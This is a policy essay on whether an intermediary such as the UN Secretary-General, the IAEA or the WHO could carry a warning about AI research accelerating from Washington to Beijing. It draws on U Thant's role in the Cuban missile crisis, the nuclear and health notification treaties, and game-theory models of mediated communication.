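International organizations have carried messages between hostile governments in two ways. Sometimes a senior official improvises, as the UN Secretary-General did during the Cuban missile crisis. For some dangers, including nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, governments have agreed in advance who must report what, to whom and how fast, and an organization passes the reports on. AI has several new international bodies but no equivalent duty to report.

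### U Thant's letters of October 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days, then announced on 22 October that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. It took effect on 24 October, while Soviet ships were at sea.

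U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, had been acting UN Secretary-General for less than a year when Soviet missiles were discovered in Cuba. He learned of them on 20 October 1962, two days before the public, according to *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009). The American mission to the UN told his military adviser, Indar Jit Rikhye, who went to the Pentagon for a secret briefing and came back with an album of photographs. Nothing suggests that Thant's office leaked the news.

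Almost half the UN's members, most of them nonaligned, urged Thant to step in. On 24 October he sent identical messages to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He asked for a voluntary pause of two to three weeks in which Moscow would stop shipping arms to Cuba and Washington would suspend the quarantine, and he offered his services. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had asked him to wait a day, but Thant refused.

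The Americans disliked Thant's message because it did not mention the missiles, so Soviet crews could have finished the sites while the navy stood aside. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called it "very dangerous". The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, scolded Thant for failing to condemn the quarantine, but he spoke without instructions. Khrushchev accepted the proposal in a cable that reached Thant at about 3:30 the next afternoon. Kennedy had replied an hour earlier without accepting it. He wrote that the secret introduction of offensive weapons had created the crisis and that the answer was to remove them, but that Stevenson was ready to discuss arrangements.

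By then Kennedy also wanted Thant to ask the Soviets to stop their ships. Late on the 24th he had received a letter from Khrushchev refusing to respect the quarantine, and a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, was approaching the line. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned him that Moscow would think the Americans had "chickened out" unless they made an issue of the first ship, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between the President and Ball, October 24*. Less than an hour later Kennedy called Ball back. He wanted to give the Soviets a way to stop "without looking like they completely crawled down", and suggested that Thant make the request.

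Stevenson telephoned Thant around midnight and got him out of bed. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Stevenson and Ball, October 25* records Stevenson's account of the call to Ball. Stevenson told Thant that he had alarming news of a possible clash at sea, suggested wording for an appeal to Khrushchev and asked whether he could assure Kennedy that Thant would send one. Thant said he did not understand all of this but would do it. He could not promise to send anything before morning because he was afraid the UN had no communications facilities at that hour.

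At 2 a.m. Secretary of State Dean Rusk cabled Stevenson exactly what Thant should tell Khrushchev. Stevenson handed Thant the points on one typed page at 10:30 a.m., and at 2:26 p.m. Thant sent the message as his own, almost word for word. Dorn and Pauk found the page in the UN archives.

Thant asked Khrushchev to keep his ships out of the interception area for a limited time. Thant also asked Kennedy, in a companion letter that Stevenson forwarded in *Telegram 1458 from USUN to Rusk, October 24*, to have American ships "do everything possible to avoid direct confrontation" for a few days. (The telegram's heading is a day early, since Thant refers in the letter to his "message of yesterday".) He asked what the United States would do, so that he could give Khrushchev an assurance. Kennedy agreed, provided the Soviets did too. Khrushchev's acceptance arrived the next morning. He had ordered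 his captains to stay out of the area, but warned that the arrangement could not last long.

Thant's letters went out about fifteen hours after Kennedy had the idea, and Khrushchev answered in less than a day. Pakistan took 17 to 21 days just to deliver Nixon's first offer to Beijing in 1970. Thant was dealing with two governments that had missions in New York and wanted a quick answer.

### How much difference Thant made

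Thant's intervention came too late to explain why most of the Soviet ships turned back, although Stevenson told a Senate committee in 1963 that it had led to their diversion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Khrushchev ordered ships outside the quarantine line to turn around shortly after Kennedy's speech on the 22nd. By the morning of the 24th, before Thant had written to anyone, the two closest were more than 500 nautical miles from the line and heading home. Thant could have affected only the few ships that kept coming, though he also gave Khrushchev a more dignified explanation for the retreat that had already begun.

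The evidence that Thant affected American behaviour is stronger. On the night of 24 October, Ball told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, about the plan to use Thant. Bundy replied that they should then leave the *Bucharest* alone until morning. Ball believed nobody meant to stop it that night anyway, but Bundy said the navy was planning a challenge at two o'clock, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 24*. In a second State Department memorandum of their calls that night, Bundy says they are arranging for nothing "fancy" to happen before morning.

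Kennedy told Macmillan the next day that he did not want to sink a ship while Thant was supposedly arranging for the Russians to stay away. On the 26th Rusk argued for giving the talks with Thant another 24 hours before adding fuel to the list of banned cargoes. He also opposed dropping flares over Cuba for night photography until the talks had been given a chance. Both men were speaking privately, so they were not praising the UN for an audience. But Kennedy was looking for reasons to go slowly, and he might have found other reasons without Thant.

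Thant also promoted the bargain that ended the crisis. In the Security Council on 24 October he suggested that the Soviets might remove the weapons if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and two days later he pressed the idea on both Stevenson and Rusk. Khrushchev proposed a similar exchange that night. Thant said he got the idea from a speech by Cuba's president on 8 October. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official in New York may have suggested it to him, in which case both superpowers were using him to float their own proposals. The United States also promised to remove its missiles from Turkey, but the president's brother Robert made that offer secretly and directly to the Soviet ambassador.

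Thant achieved less when he needed Cuba's cooperation. He flew to Havana on 30 October, but Fidel Castro refused to admit UN inspectors. A Soviet general told Thant that his men would finish dismantling the missiles by 2 November and offered to show him a site, but Thant declined. American forces counted the missiles from ships and aircraft as Soviet vessels carried them away on deck.

Historians long paid Thant little attention, and many credited Kennedy's threat of force with ending the crisis. Dorn and Pauk accept that military power played a part but argue that Thant influenced both leaders at several points. Keller (2019), in *'Responsibility of the Great Ones'*, argues that Latin American officials and citizens also helped shape the peaceful outcome through the UN and the Organization of American States. Thant's grandson, the historian Thant Myint-U, told Allan (2025), in *U Thant helped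 save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, that Thant was overlooked because a Secretary-General was often unwilling or unable to claim credit when governments were competing for it.

Thant was most effective when the American president wanted his help. He later tried for years to bring Washington and Hanoi together over Vietnam and failed. Bernard Firestone describes that effort in an article Schlesinger reviewed for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians. By then Thant had more experience in the same office, but President Johnson's administration was much less interested in his help.

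Kennedy hid behind Thant much as Nixon later hid behind Yahya Khan. This worked in 1962 because Thant was making a request, and Khrushchev could decide whether to hold back his ships without knowing who had drafted the letter. A warning about AI would lose most of its value if the sender hid its role this way. Beijing would learn little from hearing that the Secretary-General was worried about AI research, and it would not learn that the American government was worried too.

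### The duty to report a nuclear accident

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no announcement until the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The United States and China are both parties.

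The duty to report falls on the state responsible for the facility where the accident happens. It applies when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and when the release may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety in another country. The state must then do two things:

1. "Forthwith", it must notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must notify the IAEA itself. This first notice gives the nature, time and location of the accident.
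2. "Promptly", it must supply whatever further information it has that could help others limit the harm. This includes the facility involved, the cause, the likely course of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings and any protective measures.

Under Article 4 of the convention, the IAEA must then immediately inform all parties, its own member states, any other country that may be affected and the relevant international organizations. It must also give the fuller details to any party, member state or relevant organization that asks. The reporting state may supply some details in confidence, and the convention then restricts their use. Each party names a contact point that other governments can reach at any hour, and the IAEA keeps one too, whereas Thant had no similar arrangement on the night of 24 October.

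The IAEA mostly relays warnings about nuclear accidents. The state that had the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report, and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours.

The duty to report does not cover accidents whose effects will stay within a country's borders. The list of facilities and activities in the United Nations text includes reactors, fuel plants, radioactive waste, transport and various uses of radioisotopes, but not nuclear weapons. States may report other accidents under Article 3, which the IAEA contrasts with the mandatory reporting under Article 1. The five recognized nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would voluntarily report weapons accidents.

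In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government had reported a release. The IAEA collected readings and asked its members for information, but it could not compel them to answer, and none declared an accident that could explain the readings. French scientists traced the likely source to the area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service later reported high readings near Mayak, a nuclear reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, but the complex denied being the source. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a state that knew it was responsible could have argued that it had no duty to report.

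Europeans at least knew that something had happened. AI research speeding up inside a company produces no fallout for a neighbour to measure, so a duty of this kind would depend even more on the state's honesty. It would also need a different trigger, because the nuclear rules apply when an accident's effects cross a border, whereas an acceleration may involve no accident and the company may regard it as a success.

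A standing duty to report would reduce suspicion about motive. If Washington sent Beijing a special message about AI, Chinese officials would ask why it had chosen that moment. They would have less reason to ask if both governments had to report whenever they passed an agreed threshold. A government's silence would then mean either that it had not reached the threshold or that it was breaking the rules.

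### The duty to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations give the World Health Organization (WHO), which administers them, a larger role as an intermediary. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, after China was slow to report SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. The revised rules cover unfamiliar threats as well as a list of known diseases.

A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always reportable. For almost everything else, national officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

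The 24 hours begin when officials complete this assessment, not when the first patient falls ill. Under the regulations, national authorities should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, but a local hospital or city government may take much longer to report the news to them. After the first notice, the country must keep sending details such as laboratory results and case and death counts.

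Under Article 9, the WHO may consider reports from other sources without waiting for the government concerned. In practice, these sources include news stories, doctors' networks and other countries. The WHO assesses the report and then asks the country where the event is reportedly happening to verify it. Under Article 10, that country has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever information it has. If the event could be an international emergency, the WHO must offer to help assess it. If the government refuses the offer, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it.

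The WHO may keep a source's identity confidential only "where it is duly justified", so a doctor who fears punishment cannot be sure of anonymity in advance. Governments get more protection. When a country reports its own outbreak, the WHO generally may not pass the information to other countries until certain conditions are met, for instance that it has confirmed the spread of the disease or declared an international emergency. Even then, it must consult the reporting country first, and it shares the information with other governments in confidence.

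The start of the COVID-19 pandemic tested these rules. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. The WHO's monitoring system picked up an outside report of the same outbreak that day. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, received details of 44 cases on 3 January, and alerted other governments on 5 January. China did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

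The outside reports gave the WHO grounds to ask China about the outbreak before China had sent a formal notification. But the WHO then depended on Beijing for the most important facts, and could not send investigators without China's permission. Taiwan, which is not a member, had also emailed the WHO on 31 December to ask about the outbreak, and later complained that the WHO had not passed its message on to other countries. A notification system is less useful to a government that does not fully belong to it. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which has put its place in the system in doubt.

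Two features of the health rules would suit AI better than the nuclear rules would. First, the four questions leave room for judgement about an event that nobody has seen before. A version for AI might ask whether a change in the pace of research is large, whether it is unexpected, whether it could affect other countries and whether it could provoke a rival into a dangerous response. Second, the power to use outside reports would let an intermediary act on information from researchers inside a company, although they would probably want firmer protection than Article 9 gives to doctors.

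The two systems are much weaker models for handling secrets. Governments may dislike reporting an outbreak, but patient numbers do not usually give a rival a military advantage. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development might reveal which methods work, how much computing power a company has and how far ahead it is. A government could therefore want to tell its rival that the acceleration is real but refuse to share its evidence.

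### The AI bodies that exist in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Outside the UN, several governments have linked their national AI safety institutes in a network, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The International AI Safety Report is a research review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has developed a common format for reporting AI incidents.

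| Body | Mandate | United States and China | Confidential information | Able to act within days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess existing research each year, excluding military uses | Experts from both, serving as individuals; Washington voted against the appointments | No known procedure for state secrets | No; works to an annual report |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together to discuss AI governance | Open to both; Washington opposes UN governance of AI | Unsuitable; a large, mostly public meeting | No; meets once a year |
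| Network of AI institutes | Develop shared testing methods and run joint tests | United States a founding member; China outside | Some institutes hold company secrets; no known common system for sharing them | A single institute might; the network has no known alert procedure |
| International AI Safety Report | Review evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Both took part in the first edition; Washington did not back the second | Relies mainly on published evidence | No; updates take weeks or months |
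| OECD incident reporting | Help countries describe and compare AI incidents | United States a member; China outside | No known system for government secrets | Could record an event quickly; no duty to alert governments |

The UN panel comes closest to including both rivals. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality, and all serve in a personal capacity, so an American member would have no authority to speak for Washington, nor a Chinese member to accept a message for Beijing. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized international control of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the panel's list of members. If Washington used the panel to deliver a warning, it would be relying on an institution it had opposed. China has generally supported a larger role for the UN.

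The network of institutes has the opposite problem. Some members test advanced models before release under agreements with the developers, so their staff may be able to recognize an acceleration. Because China is not a member, the network could help confirm an American warning but would have no established way to deliver it. Beijing might also suspect that institutes in US-allied countries had agreed to repeat Washington's view.

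The OECD's work on incidents looks most like the nuclear and health systems, although it is voluntary. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to build for advanced AI. He said the common framework could evolve into an international AI incident response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The guide lists the centre's legal authority and governance among the open questions. The centre would also need some arrangement with China.

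The OECD's framework may not cover an acceleration. The organization defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A sharp rise in the share of research done by AI might count as a hazard, because the definition covers development and does not require harm to have occurred. But the OECD collects much of its information on incidents and hazards from news reports, and a government would probably want to send a warning well before the press reported the acceleration.

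Some evidence suggests that governments could agree on incident reporting sooner than on other measures. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance. It concluded that near-term cooperation was most feasible on training officials, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary for risks, partly because none of these requires anyone to share sensitive details or access to computing power. A convincing warning about acceleration probably would require such sharing, unlike a report that a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice. The findings are also only experts' views of what governments might accept, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it would accept even this much with the other.

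### Publishing an assessment and carrying a message

Most of these bodies publish assessments. A scientific panel gathers and debates evidence, then publishes conclusions in its own name, so it most needs expertise and independence. A carrier, which takes messages from one government to another and brings back the replies, needs access, discretion and speed. It can do this well without knowing whether a message is true, just as Thant did not need to be an expert on missiles to send his second appeal.

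An assessment could still make officials more receptive to a later warning. In 1950 American officials dismissed China's threat to intervene in Korea largely because it clashed with what they already believed about Beijing. If a panel with Chinese members had already concluded that AI was beginning to accelerate its own development, Chinese officials might take an American warning more seriously. But the panel could assess only the evidence it was allowed to see, and a few American companies might hold the most important evidence. A yearly report could also be badly out of date by the time it appeared, since the jump in Anthropic's figures took only six months.

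Publishing is also unsuitable for a government that wants to warn a rival quietly, because investors, other governments and the competing companies see the report at the same time as the rival. Beijing would not know whether Washington agreed with the report, either. With a private message, the recipient learns what the sender believes, or at least claims to believe, and can ask questions without an audience.

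The Secretary-General remains the UN's best candidate for carrying such a message. The United States and China both have missions in New York and permanent seats on the Security Council, and the Secretary-General can offer to help without a new treaty. The UN now has a 24-hour operations centre as well. Thant's handling of the photographs suggests that a Secretary-General can keep a secret for at least a couple of days, but that secret was a coming announcement that only a few people knew about. An AI warning might have to stay secret for months.

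A present-day Secretary-General would also struggle to judge the evidence. Kennedy's photographs showed missile sites that trained analysts could identify and count. The evidence for an AI acceleration would be much easier to dispute. The Secretary-General could ask members of the scientific panel for advice, but they have no known security clearances from either government, and consulting even a few of them would mean more people knew about the warning. António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, leaves office on 31 December 2026, so either government would soon have to build trust with his successor.

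## Formal models of what an intermediary adds to a message

Economists and political scientists have used game theory to study whether an intermediary can make the messages it delivers more believable. Most of this work builds on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk. In their model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender sends a message that the receiver cannot check and that has no direct effect on either of them, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

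The model can be applied to an AI acceleration warning with Washington as the sender and Beijing as the receiver. Washington knows how far the acceleration has gone, and Beijing decides how strongly to respond, for example by slowing its own AI programme or accepting limits on it. Both governments want a stronger response to a larger acceleration, but Washington always wants a somewhat stronger one than Beijing would choose if it knew the same facts.

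### A worked example of cheap talk

In the standard version, the acceleration, *s*, lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and Beijing considers every value equally likely before it hears anything. Beijing then chooses a response, *r*, on the same scale. It wants *r* to equal *s*, and its loss is the squared difference, (*r* − *s*)², so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. Washington wants *r* to equal *s* + *b*, so its loss is (*r* − *s* − *b*)². The bias, *b*, is how much stronger a response Washington wants than Beijing does. If *b* is 0.2 and the true acceleration is 0.5, Beijing's ideal response is 0.5 and Washington's is 0.7.

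If Beijing hears nothing, its best response is 0.5, the middle of the scale. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

Washington cannot solve this by reporting the exact number. When *b* is 0.2, if Beijing took such reports at face value, Washington would add 0.2 to each, and Beijing would stop believing them. Beijing can believe vaguer messages, such as a calm message if the acceleration is below 0.1 and an alarm if it is above. It responds to each with the midpoint of the range, 0.05 or 0.55. At exactly 0.1, Washington wants a response of 0.3, which is equally far from both. Below 0.1 it prefers the calm message and above 0.1 it prefers the alarm, so it has no reason to lie. A range of length *l* contributes *l*³/12 to Beijing's average loss, so the total here is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061.

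The alarm covers nine-tenths of the scale because Washington is always tempted to overstate. The calm range has length 1/2 − 2*b*, so it shrinks as the bias *b* grows. When *b* is at or above 0.25, the calm range is gone and a single direct message conveys nothing. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general formulas. A sender can use *j* different messages only if *b* is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)), and the receiver's average loss is then 1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

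*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) adds a trustworthy neutral mediator to this model. The mediator knows only what the sender reports and can recommend a response but not impose one. The paper proves that, for any bias *b* up to 0.5, no such mediator can bring the receiver's average loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, and it describes a rule that achieves this minimum. When *b* is 0.2, the minimum is 0.053.

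Under the rule for a bias of 0.2, the mediator in effect asks Washington whether the acceleration is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the mediator recommends a response of 0.2. If it is above, the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. Beijing knows the rule but cannot tell whether a recommendation of 0.2 follows a small acceleration, as it usually does, or a large one. The acceleration averages exactly 0.2 across all the cases in which the mediator recommends 0.2, so Beijing has good reason to follow the advice.

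The chance that the mediator will suppress an alarm gives Washington a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the true acceleration is 0.18, so Washington wants a response of 0.38. If the mediator never suppressed alarms, Beijing would take a calm message to mean an acceleration below 0.2 and respond at 0.1, which is 0.28 too weak for Washington. A false alarm would bring a response of 0.6, which is only 0.22 too strong, so Washington would exaggerate. When a calm message might be a suppressed alarm, Beijing responds to it at 0.2. That is only 0.18 too weak, so Washington prefers to tell the truth. Suppressing some alarms destroys information, but it also makes Washington willing to tell the truth in more cases, and the second effect is larger.

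| Bias *b* | Loss with no information | Loss with one direct message | Loss with the best neutral mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is 0.3, the mediator has to suppress about 13 percent of alarms, but its messages still carry some information, while a direct message would carry none. At a bias of 0.5 or more, Beijing's best response is 0.5 whatever it is told. The mediator helps most at a bias of 0.25, where it reduces Beijing's loss by a quarter. It adds little when the two governments nearly agree and nothing when they disagree badly enough.

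The direct column in the table allows only one message, but a longer conversation can do better. Two rounds of direct talk match the mediator for any bias up to 1/8, and some known conversations convey some information up to a bias of about 0.35. But Goltsman and colleagues proved that no conversation with a finite number of rounds matches the mediator when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. They also note that the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus *b*², so the arrangement best for Beijing on average is also best for Washington. Both would therefore have reason to accept the mediator before Washington knew how large the acceleration was.

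### Why relay alone adds no credibility

An intermediary that passes on every report word for word gives Beijing the same information it would have received directly, so Washington is just as tempted to exaggerate and Beijing is no better off. An intermediary that leaves out parts of the report by a fixed rule does no better, because Washington could have left them out itself. Goltsman and colleagues write that a "mere relay or censor" would be of no value in their setting. To improve on direct talk, the intermediary has to make what Beijing hears depend partly on chance as well as on Washington's report. When both sides have secrets, an intermediary may also improve on direct talk by withholding information, because it can decide what to tell one side after hearing from the other.

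These models assume that the two governments can already talk to each other. Pakistan's relay was useful in 1970 because it reached Zhou without passing through the State Department, a benefit the models do not include. A relay can provide access and deniability, but in these models it does not make the message more believable.

Beijing could do even better by promising in advance to respond exactly as Washington asked, up to a ceiling of 0.8. At a bias of 0.2, its average loss would then fall to 0.029. Goltsman and colleagues call this arbitration, because a third party would have to enforce the promise. No court can make China keep such a promise, so the smaller gains from mediation are more relevant.

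A mediator also helps only if the receiver has more than two possible responses. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) proved that if the receiver can choose between only two actions, a trusted mediator helps neither side compared with a long direct conversation, but with three actions it can help both. If Beijing saw only two options, launching a crash programme or ignoring the warning, a neutral mediator would add nothing for either government. It might add something if Beijing were also considering a smaller step, such as sending experts to look at the evidence.

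Washington may also want the same thing from Beijing however far the acceleration has gone. Corrao and Dai (2026) study such senders in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*. Their introductory example is a seller who wants as many sales as possible and knows whether a product suits the first two of three buyers or only the third. Each buyer will buy if they think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the product suits them. The buyers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that it suits only the third. The seller can expect at most two sales by talking to them directly.

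An online platform that cannot inspect the product can raise the average to 2.33 sales by committing to a rule. If the seller reports that the product suits only the third buyer, the platform publishes that report one time in three, which produces one sale. Otherwise it publishes a vague message that persuades all three to buy. If the seller reports that the product suits the other two, the platform publishes that report two times in three, which produces two sales, and otherwise publishes the same vague message. Both reports produce 2.33 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. If the platform could inspect the product, it could raise the average to 2.6.

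The seller must accept an occasional damaging message to be credible. Corrao and Dai show that a mediator helps such a sender only if some changes in the receiver's beliefs hurt the sender while others help. Suppose there were only two possibilities, acceleration or none, and Beijing responded more strongly the more likely it thought acceleration was. A mediator would not help Washington if it always wanted a stronger response, because there would be no unwelcome message to discourage exaggeration. Corrao and Dai also prove that whenever a mediator that can check the sender's reports would do better than direct talk, a mediator that cannot check them does worse than one that can. This supports choosing an intermediary with its own experts.

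### Why a partial intermediary may be more credible

The neutral mediator in these models has no aims of its own. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd asked when an intermediary with its own information and aims would tell the truth. He concluded that a mediator that wants only peace has a reason to lie.

In his model, one government holds 60 percent of something in dispute but has only a 40 percent chance of winning a war over it. Its opponent may be ready to fight for more, or may be bluffing. The holder can avoid war by making a concession, but does not want to concede anything to an opponent that would back down anyway. A mediator advises the holder, using information about the opponent that is right 60 percent of the time.

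With Kydd's illustrative values, a holder offers the opponent 50 percent if it believes the opponent is probably reluctant to fight, and about 58 percent if it believes the opponent is probably ready to fight. If a mediator learns that the opponent is probably reluctant and reports this truthfully, the holder bargains harder and the chance of war is 20 percent. If the mediator lies and says the opponent is ready to fight, the chance of war falls to about 3 percent. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always say that the opponent is ready to fight. The holder knows this, so it ignores the advice even when it is true.

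A mediator that also wants the holder to keep a large share has a reason to tell the holder when the opponent is probably bluffing, so the holder can believe the mediator when it urges a concession. Kydd measures this partiality on a scale where 0 means that the mediator does not care who gets what and 1 means that it values the holder's share as much as the holder does. With the same illustrative values, the mediator tells the truth if its partiality is between about 0.8 and 1.4, so mild sympathy is not enough. Above 1.4, the mediator is what Kydd calls "more royalist than the king" and would conceal a real danger of war to spare the holder a concession.

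Kydd compares two cases. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent General Vernon Walters to tell President Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to believe the warning whether or not it was true. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Yugoslav President Slobodan Milošević, and the Russians warned Milošević to take a NATO ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Russia had supported Serbia, so its warning was more credible than Haig's. Kydd acknowledges a counterargument that Russia no longer sided with Milošević by then and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

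The theory also partly supports the CIA's complaint in 1950 that India, which wanted US forces to stop at the 38th parallel, was too biased to be trusted. By the same logic, Beijing might discount an AI warning from a neutral state known mainly for its concern about AI safety, because such a state would urge caution even if it doubted the American evidence. A state that wanted China to remain competitive in AI would be more likely to tell Beijing if it thought Washington was exaggerating, so its support for the warning would be more credible.

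Such a state may be hard to find. Kydd notes that a mediator close to one side may know little about the other, and a government that Beijing trusts on AI is unlikely to have seen inside American laboratories. No mediator can side with both parties on the same question, although Kydd allows that it might favour each on a different issue. A friend of both, such as Pakistan, might do this.

A partial intermediary also does not stop the sender from bluffing. If Beijing believed whatever the intermediary said, and the intermediary believed whatever Washington said, Washington would exaggerate to the intermediary. The intermediary needs some other source of information, such as its own intelligence or technical experts.

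### When both governments have secrets

A warning might lead to talks in which each government knows something about its own AI programme that the other does not. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models such a dispute, in which each government knows whether it is strong or weak. The mediator has no information, money or power of its own. It hears from each side in private, then either recommends a settlement or gives up. War follows if the mediator gives up or either side refuses the settlement.

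Suppose the prize is worth 1 and war would destroy 30 percent of it, leaving 0.7. Each government is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a war between equals, each expects half of the remainder, or 0.35, while a strong government takes all of it from a weak one. This example follows the simplified version of the model in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020). Subjects in that paper's experiment were more honest with a mediator but no more peaceful.

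If the governments talk directly, a weak government that admits its weakness to a strong one gets only 0.3, so it is tempted to claim to be strong. Talks between two governments that both claim to be strong have to fail four times in five to discourage this bluff. The overall chance of war is then 20 percent, even though both sides tell the truth.

A mediator can do better by hiding some of what it hears. When a strong government faces a weak one, the mediator recommends a split of 0.7 to 0.3 five times in eight and an equal split otherwise. When both are strong, it recommends an equal split half the time and otherwise lets the talks fail. A strong government offered an equal split cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and it does just as well by accepting as by fighting. Weak governments lose less by admitting their weakness, so the mediator can let talks between strong governments fail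 less often, and the chance of war falls to 12.5 percent.

Hörner and colleagues find that mediation beats direct talk either when war would do great damage compared with what a strong government could gain from fighting a weak one, or when strong governments are neither too common nor too rare. In the example, a government's chance of being strong has to be between 40 and 57 percent for mediation to do better. Below that range, direct talk works just as well, and above it, both governments would accept an equal split without exchanging any information.

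In 2010, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay used a very similar model but found that shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets each side separately, does no better than direct talk. Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle diplomacy* (2024) treats such private meetings as the way mediation works in practice, so the result matters beyond this one model. Hörner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each government is hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's model it hides its own cost of fighting, while in Hörner and colleagues' model it hides its strength, which also determines how well its opponent would do in a war.

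Secret evidence that AI is accelerating is closer to hidden strength than to hidden willingness to bear costs, because American progress would change China's position whatever Beijing thought about the costs of competing. If Washington were instead hiding how much money or risk it would accept to stay ahead, Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that a mediator would add nothing.

More recent work blurs this distinction. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies players who report their secrets to an uninformed mediator, receive private recommendations and then all act. Each player wants to do more when the others do more, as two governments might in an AI race. Each player's secret concerns only its own payoffs, as in Fey and Ramsay's model, yet a mediator can sometimes convey information when public talk conveys none.

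The mediator fails completely if the players who most want to act strongly also benefit least, or suffer most, when others do so. Dai and Merotto illustrate this with companies setting prices. A company with high costs wants to charge more, but it gains less than others when its competitors raise their prices, because it makes less on each sale. Companies with secret costs therefore cannot share anything useful through the mediator, but those with secret information about demand sometimes can, provided the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

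An AI race could easily resemble the case of secret costs, because the government most eager to speed up may also have the most to lose if its rival does the same. But Dai and Merotto assume that knowing one player's secret gives no information about another's. If American laboratories had found a way to automate AI research, that would be strong evidence that Chinese laboratories could do so too. Dai and Merotto's result therefore does not settle whether mediation would fail between Washington and Beijing.

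### Senders who hide behind an intermediary

Deniability can make a sender less honest. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li 2010) models a sender that cares about its reputation and may be honest or pushing an agenda. The sender's message passes through an intermediary that has no information of its own and may be pushing the same agenda. The receiver hears only the intermediary, acts, and later learns the truth.

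A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the sender always knows whether there is an acceleration, and the chance of one is 50 percent. The sender and the intermediary each have a 50 percent chance of being honest, and a dishonest one always raises the alarm. An alarm that comes directly from the sender is true with probability 67 percent. If it comes through the intermediary, this falls to 57 percent, because either of them may have invented it. But if the alarm proves false, the receiver of a direct alarm knows that the sender was dishonest, while the receiver of a relayed one still thinks there is a 33 percent chance that the sender was honest.

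In Li's full model, this protection from blame outweighs the loss of credibility, so a sender with an agenda lies more often when it uses such an intermediary. The sender and the intermediary also influence each other, so when the intermediary has more to lose from being caught in a lie, both become more truthful. But if the intermediary may be pushing the opposite agenda, Li finds that a more truthful intermediary makes the sender less truthful.

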